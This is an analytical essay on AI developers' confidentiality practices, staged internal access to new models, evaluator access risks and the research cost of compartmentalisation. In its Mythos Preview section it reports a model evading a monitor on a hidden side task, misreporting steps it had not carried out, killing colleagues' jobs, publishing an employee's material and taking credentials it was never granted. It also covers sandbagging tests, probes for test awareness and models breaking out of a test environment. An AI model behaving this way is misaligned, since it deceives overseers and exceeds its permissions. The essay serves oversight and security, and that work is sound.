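The fourth category, which includes training methods and architectures, creates a different problem because the staff who handle this information remember it. One evaluator can work with several companies, as METR has with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Someone who has seen how one company cleans its training data may unintentionally reveal the method by asking a question at another, without copying any files. Charnock and colleagues call this the transfer of tacit knowledge. Redacting reports does not prevent it, because the evaluators have already seen what the company removes.

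Giving each developer its own team of evaluators prevents one person from exposing several companies or carrying ideas between them. It doesn't necessarily reduce the expected harm from leaks. Suppose five developers each need six evaluators. A shared team would have six people who each know the secrets of all five developers, while separate teams would have 30 people who each know the secrets of one. If everyone is equally likely to leak, the expected number of developers affected is the same. Separate teams also require five times as many qualified people in a small field, and they leave nobody who can compare the companies directly.

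METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company is developing it, and they refer to it by a codename. Colleagues can then help with general methods without learning whose model is being tested. Like OpenAI's information tents, this system relies on people to follow the rules in conversation, which is a weakness.

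Having evaluators work on the developer's own equipment also helps, because files never have to leave the company. But a company that supplies an evaluator's laptop may be able to see which documents the evaluator opens and whom they message, so an employee who wants to report a problem in confidence would be wise to use another channel.

### The RUSI matrix and one request for activations

For each request, a developer has to decide which of these risks matter. Hurel and colleagues offer a grid for this that rates each kind of access against eight risks. They based it on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. A high rating means the access is a primary route to the harm, which would be significantly harder to cause without it. A medium rating means the access makes the harm easier to cause but is not the main route.

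Suppose an evaluator wants to find out whether a model recognises when it is being tested. A model may not write this down, so she plans to look for signs of it in the activations. She will record one layer while the model reads 2,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from ordinary use, and then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. The grid puts her under "model internals (read)":

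| Risk | Rating | How it could happen | Safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | High | Someone copies the weights or the architecture | An environment that allows no exports, logged sessions, screening, a duty to destroy data |
| Rebuilding its abilities | Medium | Design details help a rival build something similar | Access limited to the task, review of queries, non-compete clauses |
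| Tampering | Not rated | Reading does not change the model | None needed for this request |
| Getting past safeguards | Medium | Knowledge of the internals makes attacks more precise | A limited time window, agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Use in an attack | Medium | Someone uses the data to manipulate the model's behaviour | Vetting, prompt reports of dangerous abilities to the developer |
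| Accidental exposure | High | Badly configured storage reveals a weights file | Software that blocks leaks, training, a duty to report incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | An attacker takes over a research account | Hardware keys, monitoring, a security check on the evaluator beforehand |
| Access that outlasts the work | Not rated | A forgotten account keeps working | Automatic expiry, a checklist for the end of the project |

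The two ratings are high largely because this category is broad. It covers reading both activations and weights, and both ratings refer mainly to the weights. An evaluator who receives one layer's activations through an interface never handles the weights file, so the risk that she enables theft is probably medium at most. Hurel and colleagues say their ratings are only indicative and may change with context. A developer that relied on the "high" rating alone might refuse a request it could grant safely.

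An outside evaluator who trains a probe inside the developer's protected environment can leave with only the probe and its scores, so there is almost nothing on her own computers for anyone to steal or expose by accident. If she records one layer of the model over 2,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, and the layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the recordings come to 40 GB. The finished probe needs only one number for each of the layer's 10,000, so it takes up about 20 KB, two million times less than the recordings.

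The grid's missing rating for access that outlasts the work is harder to justify. According to the study itself, such access makes every other risk worse, and METR's March attacker added their own login so they could come back. Her account should expire the day the project ends, even without a rating.

She may later want to change the activations to see whether the model behaves differently when it no longer recognises a test. This would be a better experiment because it could show that recognising a test affects behaviour. But it would involve writing to the model's internals, the grid's most dangerous category, which is rated high for tampering, getting past safeguards, use in an attack, and access that outlasts the work. The developer could treat this as a second request, give her a separate copy of the model to alter, and delete the copy afterwards.

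The grid is a limited guide to how often things go wrong because its ratings are mostly expert judgement, Google supported the work, and few developers publish their incidents. One real case supports the concern about accidental exposure. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the full set soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. An evaluator who works through an interface never receives the weights.

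Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries use when visitors need to see secrets: document rooms on the company's premises, escorts, records of every file opened, and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' own devices. They are more cautious about newer cryptographic tools, some of which are still too slow for large models or need every party online at the same time. All of these measures take up the developer's staff time, which may already be scarce before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle evaluators' requests and using a common standard for the terms, so that the two sides do not have to negotiate every review from scratch.

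## When staff may start using a new model

A developer's staff may use a new model for weeks before outside evaluators see it. Anthropic's employees began working with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company introduced the model in April. Employees can also do more damage with a new model than most evaluators could, because they connect it to the company's real code and clusters. The developer therefore has to decide when each group may start using the model, and what the company needs to know about it before then.

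### Letting people in by stages

A careful developer would give people access to a new model in stages. The team that trains the model has to come first, followed by testers, a few selected teams, the rest of the staff and finally customers. Each group uses the model in new ways, so each stage needs its own evidence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the whole sequence as a procedure, but their decisions in 2026 include an example of every stage.

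| Who may use the model | What the company should establish first | A case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The training team | The training environments are isolated, and monitors cover them | OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run while it raised its security requirements |
| Testers | The test environment is sealed, and somebody can stop a run | Anthropic paused cyber tests until it had new rules for them |
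| Selected teams | Early tests show no sign that the model would act against the company | Anthropic limited staff use of a frontier model while it continued testing |
| All staff | Real work by the selected teams has exposed no serious problem, and monitoring can cope with more users | Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before opening it widely |
| Customers | Safeguards against misuse hold up under attack | Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers improved |

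Opening a model to all staff is also a legal matter in California, because of SB 53's rule on extensive internal use.

The companies have published less about who decides. Before Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff, research leaders reviewed a recommendation based on the tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement on how a new model changes the company's published risk assessment. In July, OpenAI promised to take its review of the Hugging Face incident to its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee. In its posts about Astra, the model it restricted that summer, OpenAI did not name the people who allowed paused work to resume.

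Research leaders understand a new model better than almost anyone, but they also have a lot to gain from using it. A company that requires two people to approve copying a checkpoint could also require two people, one of them the head of security, to decide when staff may start using a new model.

### One day of testing for Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced its 24-hour review because it could see during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. With earlier models, staff could use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, including in coding tools that let a model take many actions without asking. According to the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept the model's first usable version out of those tools and gave it only to a small group of testers.

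Staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They gave the model a week of real requests that employees had sent to coding agents, and monitored its responses. They tested whether it could evade safeguards, and whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Security specialists tried to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important encryption keys. For one check, researchers altered the model's activations to make it less likely to recognise that it was being tested.

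The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and the team found no sign that it was consistently pursuing goals of its own. The team also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. The team recommended going ahead despite these findings.

Ordinary use then revealed behaviour that the review had missed. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job, it ended all similar jobs, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. In another case it posted an employee's technical material on a public website against the employee's wishes. It also searched the memory of running programs and found credentials that Anthropic had deliberately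 not given it. The company admitted it had not known how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the failure. The worst behaviour was rare and tended to appear in very long sessions, which the company's automated tests could not imitate convincingly. The small group of testers used the model in fewer ways than the whole staff later did. The 24-hour limit also encouraged people to look for the most blatant problems.

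Rare behaviour is especially hard to catch in a day. Anthropic's full automated audit, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another, has 2,300 sessions. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 sessions, an audit of that size has about a one in five chance of catching it. Early versions of Mythos Preview clearly tried to hide what they had done in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and at that rate the chance is below one in 400. The real chances are probably higher, because the audit uses situations designed to bring out bad behaviour, but it may still miss behaviour that appears only in situations nobody thought to include.

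A longer review by the same small group would help only a little. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees who each run 20 sessions a day, and one session in 20,000 causes a serious incident. A test group of 50 has a 5% chance of seeing an incident on its first day. If the company then gives everyone access, it should expect three incidents a day. If it takes two days to work out how to respond to the first, it should expect about six more in that time.

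If it gave access to 300 people instead, it should expect an incident about every three days, and would probably have at most one more during those two days. The company would learn just as much from the first incident and have far less damage to repair. Anthropic seems to have skipped this middle stage with Mythos Preview, going from a small test group to widespread use once the review ended.

Anthropic thinks the review was still worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models. It is preparing to practise on earlier snapshots and run more tests inside the tools staff use.

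The public learned about the risks later than the staff did. The most capable model in Anthropic's February risk report was Claude Opus 4.6, and the company did not publish its assessment of Mythos Preview until April. For more than five weeks, employees used a model more capable than any covered in Anthropic's published risk assessments.

### The pauses around Astra

OpenAI's restrictions applied earlier in a model's development than Anthropic's and also covered the people who train and test models. OpenAI's restrictions are easy to confuse with one another because the company paused several kinds of work in July and August 2026 for overlapping reasons.

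Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company soon restored code execution in a safer, more limited form, then reviewed the other workloads one by one. OpenAI also halted some reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra, for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and tested them with simulated attacks.

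Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI soon had a separate reason to restrict it. On the night of 6 August the company concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. It announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical under the company's Preparedness Framework if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

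- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

From 7 August, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The controls included isolated test environments, limits on networks and tools, and stronger encryption for the weights. The company also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. A researcher whose permissions had not changed might still have had to stop an experiment because its environment did not meet the new controls.

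OpenAI changed its controls before it was sure that Astra warranted the Critical rating. It confirmed the rating only on 1 September (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). By then Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. In another test, which used 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and exploited two others that nobody had reported. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, Astra could have spent another 25 days running under the old controls.

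Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety. Anthropic dropped a similar commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

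Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August a significant number of Astra and cyber workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. This seems right, because the company needed the results to decide whether other uses of Astra could resume. But it also gives teams a reason to describe their experiments as safety research, so somebody outside those teams should decide what qualifies.

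OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold for longer than the two-week halt. It first did smaller training runs to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

| What OpenAI paused | Reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models that could execute code or use internet-capable tools in research clusters | The Hugging Face incident | Case by case |
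| Some reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Hardening research environments after the incident | After two weeks |
| Astra and cyber work that did not meet the stricter controls | Possible Critical capability | As each workload met the new standard |
| The largest reinforcement learning run | Securing its environment and gathering evidence of safe behaviour | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | No separate reason given | Still on hold on 1 September |

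The published evidence for restarting is encouraging but indirect. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its models had been running when they broke out, and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public product's safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But the large runs OpenAI held back were meant to produce future versions of Astra, and more training could change how a model behaves, so the company has to keep repeating such tests during those runs.

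Customers were the last group, and OpenAI planned to divide them too. At launch, only a small group of testers would be able to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. This stage depended on different evidence: how the model responds when users try to get past its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that refused every request could still have been too dangerous to run in a badly isolated research cluster, because the models that attacked Hugging Face in July did so without being asked.

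### Models that stay inside the company

In August 2026, Anthropic's staff were heavily using Model 2, a system the company had no plans to release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions without intending to release them, and that Model 2 was one of these (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. Its lead on a general index of capability was much smaller, about a month of progress. thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have specialised it for internal work, or may have held it back because it was too dangerous or would help competitors. Anthropic's statement to Axios does not support any one of these explanations over the others.

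Anthropic was also less sure how capable Model 2 was than it had been about earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. This is a problem for any system of stages, because if two models both get nearly every question right, a company can't use the scores to decide that one of them needs a longer review. It has to rely more on what staff notice when they use the model, and they can notice very little until they have access.

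By November, people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep all future frontier models for internal use, partly because many employees doubted that the companies could release them safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). When Mills asked Anthropic about the debate, a spokesperson answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

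The summer's events support that answer. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a model OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and believes they would have prevented the break-in, so in that respect the public products were safer than the internal prototype.

Keeping a model internal removes some dangers. Customers can't use it to plan attacks or train an imitation on its answers, and the developer can withdraw it without disrupting anyone else's business. But a thief can still steal the weights, an employee can misuse the model, and the model can do damage with the access it has. The model's work can also leave the company. Model 2 generated training data, so a subtle flaw in that data could end up in a later model that the company sells.

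Dario Amodei said that later in 2026, Anthropic let its own employees make only limited use of a model while it tested the model further and tightened its monitoring and controls (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Mythos Preview does not seem to have gone through this middle stage.

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The two delays had different remedies. Classifiers can block a customer's request for a weapon, while better monitoring of employees' agents can help catch one that deletes a colleague's jobs. Neither safeguard does much about the other problem. A company could therefore be ready to release a model to customers under strict safeguards before it is ready to let its own staff run the model with broad permissions. Companies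 usually give staff access first, partly because it is convenient.

Amodei wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploy one internally, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. A model like Model 2 would then need an assessment before staff adopted it, even if no customer ever used it.

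### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic announced another kind of restriction on 30 November, along with a delay to its next pretraining run. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might get longer. He wants to prevent a loop in which each model immediately speeds up work on the next, until people lose control of the process.

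The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommends. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, each model can help build its immediate successor for 76 days. A 60-day wait leaves 30 days, and a 90-day wait leaves none.

Staff can also keep using older models during the wait. If the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one, a 14-day wait sets the company back by less than three days. Anthropic's rule therefore slows progress only slightly. It may be more useful as a trial period, if the company lets staff use the new model for other work and monitors it closely. Two weeks of varied use would produce far more evidence than Anthropic's one-day review of Mythos Preview.

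That would also ease a problem Anthropic found with its one-day review. The review mainly limited who could use the model, and a small group could not use it in enough different ways to reveal its faults. The 14-day rule limits what the model can be used for, so in principle thousands of employees could use it, but not for the work where a hidden flaw would be most likely to spread to the next model.

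Restrictions by person are easier to enforce than restrictions by task, because an account either has access to the model or doesn't, while a task may be hard to classify. A researcher who asks why a program is slow could be fixing an internal website or speeding up the next training run. Better tests might help with safety and also show the company how to train a stronger model. If the rule is read literally, even research to make the next model more honest could count as improving it.

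A company could enforce much of the rule through the permissions it gives to agents. For 14 days, agents running the new model would be unable to change training code, start training jobs or add text to the training data. A researcher could still ask the model for advice in a chat window and type in the changes herself. This loophole matters less if the concern is a misaligned model, because a person would at least read each suggestion before it reached the training code. But a researcher who intends harm could exploit it, and restricting tasks does little to stop her from stealing the weights or asking for help with a weapon, so a company still has to limit who has access.

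OpenAI's controls on Astra depended on where the model ran, not on who was using it or for what purpose. Software can check an environment's network settings more reliably than it can judge a researcher's intentions. But even a perfectly isolated environment does not protect the next training run if the new model writes flawed training code and staff copy it into that run.

The effect of Anthropic's rule also depends on when the 14 days begin. Constantin describes the wait as starting after training, but Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview while the company was still adjusting how it trained the model. If employees can use early versions to improve the next model before the 14 days begin, the wait could have almost no effect. Anthropic could prevent this by applying the restriction to every early version from the day staff first get it until 14 days after training ends.

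Small improvements could also weaken the rule. Model 2 was only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and a company that trains many exploratory versions might decide that no single one advances the frontier. Comparing each version with the last model that completed the wait would be safer, because a series of small improvements would eventually trigger a new wait.

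## What compartmentalisation costs in research speed

Anthropic's 14-day rule costs research a fixed amount of time. Compartments cost each researcher a few minutes at a time, many times a day, so the total is harder to measure. The argument that strict compartments slow research too much has four premises:

1. Researchers need many versions of a model, and their colleagues' results, within easy reach.
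2. Approvals and isolated networks delay their work.
3. These delays compound over many experiments.
4. A developer that slows down loses to a less careful one.

If all four are true, a careful company could make the world less safe by guarding its models too strictly.

Researchers use many versions of a model. Someone testing five ways of rewarding a model for honesty produces five new sets of weights and has to compare them with one another and the original. She can do this without having the weight files if an interface lets her name a version, run it and read the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic considered a trial in which staff would reach its models only through such interfaces, even for research and training. It chose other projects, so there is no published evidence on whether researchers could work this way.

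An interface helps less when a compartment hides knowledge. A researcher can ask for a checkpoint because she knows it exists. But if another team has already found that one of her five rewards fails, and she isn't allowed to know about that team's project, she has no reason to ask and may spend a week finding out for herself.

### Ten experiments a day

How much approvals slow research depends heavily on what each approval covers. Suppose a researcher runs ten short experiments one after another in an eight-hour day, so each takes 48 minutes, including the time to read the result and plan the next. If each experiment also needs a 30-minute approval, each one takes 78 minutes.

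| Rule | Experiments finished in a day | Working days for 100 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 10 | 10 |
| One approval for the whole day | 9 | About 11 |
| One approval for each experiment | 6 | About 17 |

One approval a day takes the researcher half an hour, while separate approvals take her about three hours. The daily approval could be limited to two named checkpoints, one reviewed program and a set amount of output, and could expire at six in the evening. Someone who stole her account could use that access until six, but ten separate approvals would have let the same program read the same files. Separate approvals protect the company much more if she wants to use a different checkpoint each time or run unreviewed code.

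The table also assumes that each result determines the next experiment. If the ten experiments are independent, she can submit all the requests at nine o'clock and wait only once. She can also read or write while she waits, although switching between tasks also slows her down.

Approvers lose time too. If 200 researchers each make ten requests a day and each request takes three minutes to read carefully, the reading takes 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than twelve people. If each researcher instead made one request a day and each took ten minutes to read, the total would be about 33 hours. Approvers would also be more likely to stay attentive with fewer requests.

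Even the broadest approval doesn't remove the delays caused by an isolated network, because researchers can't predict which software packages they will need later in the day.

### When delays compound

Delays to unrelated experiments add up, but delays compound when the late result would have sped up later research, as a more efficient training method would. RAND's study of algorithmic insights cited an estimate that such advances halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. If a company advanced 20% more slowly, each halving would take ten months. After two years, it would need about 50% more computing power than a rival that had kept the eight-month pace to reach the same performance, and would be almost five months behind.

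That is probably too pessimistic, because the estimate describes progress across the whole field, and a company with strict compartments can still read what others publish. Many of its own experiments use small models that need little protection. If only two of the researcher's ten experiments require a 30-minute approval, the ten take nine hours instead of eight. She then works 11% more slowly, compared with 38% when all ten require approval.

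The supply of GPUs may also limit research more than people's time does. If other jobs are always waiting for GPUs, a delay to one researcher's experiment lets a colleague's run sooner, and the company completes as many experiments as before. It still loses something if the delayed experiment was the more important one.

### Anthropic's secured research environment

Invented figures can show which rules slow research, but a trial is needed to measure by how much. The best direct evidence comes from a prototype at Anthropic, which the company first proposed in February 2026 as a "mock secure research environment". Anthropic planned to copy its main workflows and infrastructure on a very small scale under extreme security, partly to learn how much productivity would fall. The design included isolated networks, "green lines" for a few limited remote connections, and matching physical security.

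Anthropic began the project by 2 April and planned to finish a list of components, with a first analysis of costs and timelines, by 15 May. On 5 May it postponed that deadline to 30 September because it wanted the same resources for the wider security work it had started in April. Anthropic also wrote in its roadmap's update log that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. The SL5 standard, which requires such a network, has a target date of 2028 or 2029. If that date and Anthropic's forecast for powerful AI are both right, the network would come too late for the models that most need it.

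By 19 October Anthropic had built the prototype, looked into the systems that would take longest to adapt to working without outside connections, and listed the controls it would need. It was starting to use those controls day to day. Most of the effort went into environments where it runs workloads to measure lost productivity, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic did not focus on the physical controls in its prototype. Researchers might notice these controls most, because the SL5 draft would have them work in shielded rooms, usually with an escort. A measurement from the prototype would therefore understate how much the full standard would slow research.

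There is no public estimate of how much compartmentalisation slows research. Anthropic's full-time employees and board may have seen one, since they receive the full version of the roadmap and the public version is partly redacted. OpenAI has not given a figure for how much its own stricter environments slow research either.

The October update is more encouraging than the one in May, since Anthropic would be unlikely to adopt controls it had found severely slowed research. But it may have started with those that slow research least. It is also much easier to run a finished model in isolation than to do research that way.

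### Six weeks and more than a hundred staff

Anthropic has been more specific about a separate delay, the postponement of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) disclosed it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the two main purposes were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) contains the passage, as posted on LessWrong.

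Pretraining of Anthropic's next model should start in January, and the company has given no date for the finished model. Some press reports make this sound like a delay to a release, and Constantin's headline says the model itself has slipped to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covers the separate pause in general releases, which Anthropic tied to its misuse classifiers. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the pretraining delay with the phrase "paused the development", which is too broad. A footnote to the essay says that smaller-scale research continued and would let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

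Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Rojas notes that dozens of others had already left those teams for alignment and security work, with no date for their return. The spring security effort relied mostly on product engineers, so this transfer takes staff more directly from the research that makes models stronger. Engineers will also spend some time replacing outside software with Anthropic's own code, which Deutscher describes as part of the effort to protect the weights.

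These figures do not measure how much compartments slow research. Anthropic has not said how much of the six weeks, or how many of the staff, it needs for security rather than alignment. The delay to prepare better defences also happens only once, whereas compartments slow research for as long as they last. A company whose rules slowed its research by 12% would lose about six weeks of work every year.

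The delay may also have set research back less than it seems. A LessWrong reader called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another reader replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a sham. That seems a fair answer to the suggestion of outright deception, but a genuine pause can still come at a convenient time.

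### Losing to a less careful developer

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Losing six weeks would cut a company's three-month lead nearly in half.

Two arguments support protecting that lead. *The Checklist*, an older essay on what success in AI safety would require, argues that safety work depends on access to frontier technology and calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority". Amodei argues that a leading company has more power to move its competitors towards good practices, for example when job candidates tell other employers which practice made them choose Anthropic. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

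Another LessWrong reader, RogerDearnaley, put rough numbers on the argument. Suppose AI development has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company moves fast and leads, but only 60% if a less careful one leads. Each increase of ten percentage points in the chance that the careful company loses its lead would then lower the chance of a good outcome by two points. On these figures, the careful company would be making a mistake if it stopped alone.

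Stricter compartments are a much smaller step than stopping, and they protect the lead as well as reduce it. A company that is six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers loses between 12% and 23% of its lead if it spends six weeks on security. If a Chinese developer steals the weights, the company loses nearly all of its lead. On RogerDearnaley's figures, if theft would be as bad as being overtaken, compartments are worthwhile whenever they reduce the chance of theft by more than they raise the chance of being overtaken. People who disagree about how likely theft is will therefore disagree about compartments, even if they agree about everything else.

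It is also doubtful that a careful company has to be first. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in the blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate. If so, losing a little speed harms the world less than the fourth premise implies.

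Competitors may slow down too. OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model in the summer, and Deutscher reports that OpenAI has taken a step like Anthropic's pretraining delay with its next flagship. Fortune (2026) wrote in September that the two companies seemed to be competing to be more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. If both accept a delay, their relative positions change little, but other developers can still catch up.

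Investors do not seem to have thought the delay ruinous. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is weak evidence, because the company had been publicly traded for only eleven days and its shares could have risen for other reasons.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that estimate is right, security rules that halved the company's speed would return it to roughly its pace of autumn 2025. Whether the company could accept that slowdown would depend almost entirely on what its competitors did.

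### Los Alamos and the wartime patent office

Secrecy in the Second World War lasted long enough to affect which problems people worked on. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project to build the first atomic bombs, wanted each scientist to know only what the job required. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bombs, thought physicists had to discuss their problems to solve them. He held a regular colloquium where scientific staff heard about work across the laboratory, and Groves reluctantly accepted it.

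The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young technicians solved three problems in nine months without knowing what their calculations were for. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months, nine times the rate. He was telling the story decades later, and the group also improved its methods, so secrecy may not account for the whole difference. But the technicians made some of those improvements themselves once they understood the work.

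Openness at Los Alamos exposed secrets to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there who was passing them to the Soviet Union. Stricter compartments might have limited what he learned, but he would still have known a great deal because he worked on the design of the plutonium bomb.

Los Alamos allowed open discussion inside a fenced site where the army restricted travel and censors read the mail. Its example therefore supports having a few large compartments with strict controls around them, rather than no compartments at all. An AI company cannot fully copy those controls, because its researchers go home at night and may join a competitor next year, taking with them whatever they learned in a large compartment.

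*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) provides evidence on a much larger scale. From July 1940 the US patent office could order inventors to keep an application secret, which also suspended their patent. It issued about 11,200 such orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications, on subjects such as radar and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. Gross identified about three quarters of the secret applications in government archives and combined them with records of nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. He excluded applications from the atomic bomb project, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

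Gross compared secret patents with one another because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, which would make a comparison with ordinary patents misleading. Secret patents later received more than one and a half times as many citations as others of the same type and year. An invention from 1940 could be secret for five years, while one from 1945 was secret for only a few months. In a 2019 version of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019). Patent examiners added most of these citations to identify related inventions, so the gap suggests that longer secrecy prevented some later inventions that would have built on the hidden ones.

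Gross also found costs to the companies involved:

- Secrecy added about two and a half years to the wait for patents filed in 1940 and 1941, doubling the usual time.
- Companies with a larger share of their wartime applications under secrecy were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without government research contracts accounted for most of it.
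- Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy did. The gap had closed by 1949.

The secrecy also seems to have worked. New terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in print until the war ended.

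The comparison with AI companies fails in several ways. A secrecy order hid an invention from everyone outside the company that made it, while a compartment hides a result from colleagues. AI companies already keep many methods from their competitors, so they already suffer much of the harm that Gross measured. The orders also stopped companies from profiting from their inventions, which probably explains much of their retreat from the affected fields, and salaried researchers don't have that reason to change subject. Secrecy orders lasted for months or years, whereas a request for a checkpoint may take half an hour.

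The loss of later inventions is the finding that applies best, especially to information tents. If inventions from 1945 received 15% more citations than those from 1940, the 1940 inventions received about 13% fewer, which is a noticeable but not crippling loss after as much as five years of secrecy. An AI company could reduce its own loss by giving a few trusted people access to several tents and asking them to notice when one team has solved another's problem. These people would be obvious targets for spies, so the company would have to protect them as carefully as the people who can copy weights.

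### Agents inside the sealed environment

Many of the delays caused by isolation arise because human researchers need offices, escorts and a way to talk to colleagues outside. An AI agent can do all its work inside a sealed environment, and the company can delete its working memory afterwards. A researcher could send in a question in the morning and receive a short, checked summary in the evening without entering the compartment. The model would have to run inside the isolated network. Anthropic's plan for isolated environments could make this possible, although the company has not said that this is its purpose.

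The agent would still need someone to copy in software and papers. A researcher who sees only the summary might take longer to notice that the agent had misunderstood the question.

Approvals slow agents even more than they slow people. If an agent needs 30 minutes to run an experiment and one minute to plan the next, a 30-minute approval cuts its speed by almost half, compared with 38% for the researcher in the earlier example. Agents also make far more requests. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. If agents asked for approval as often per hour as people do, approvers would have seven times as many requests to read. They probably couldn't keep up, since even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents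 produce.

Agents could also review requests. If a model answered each request within a minute, the researcher with ten experiments would finish nine a day, as many as with a single daily approval, and each experiment would still be checked separately. OpenAI took an early step in this direction when it used GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions.

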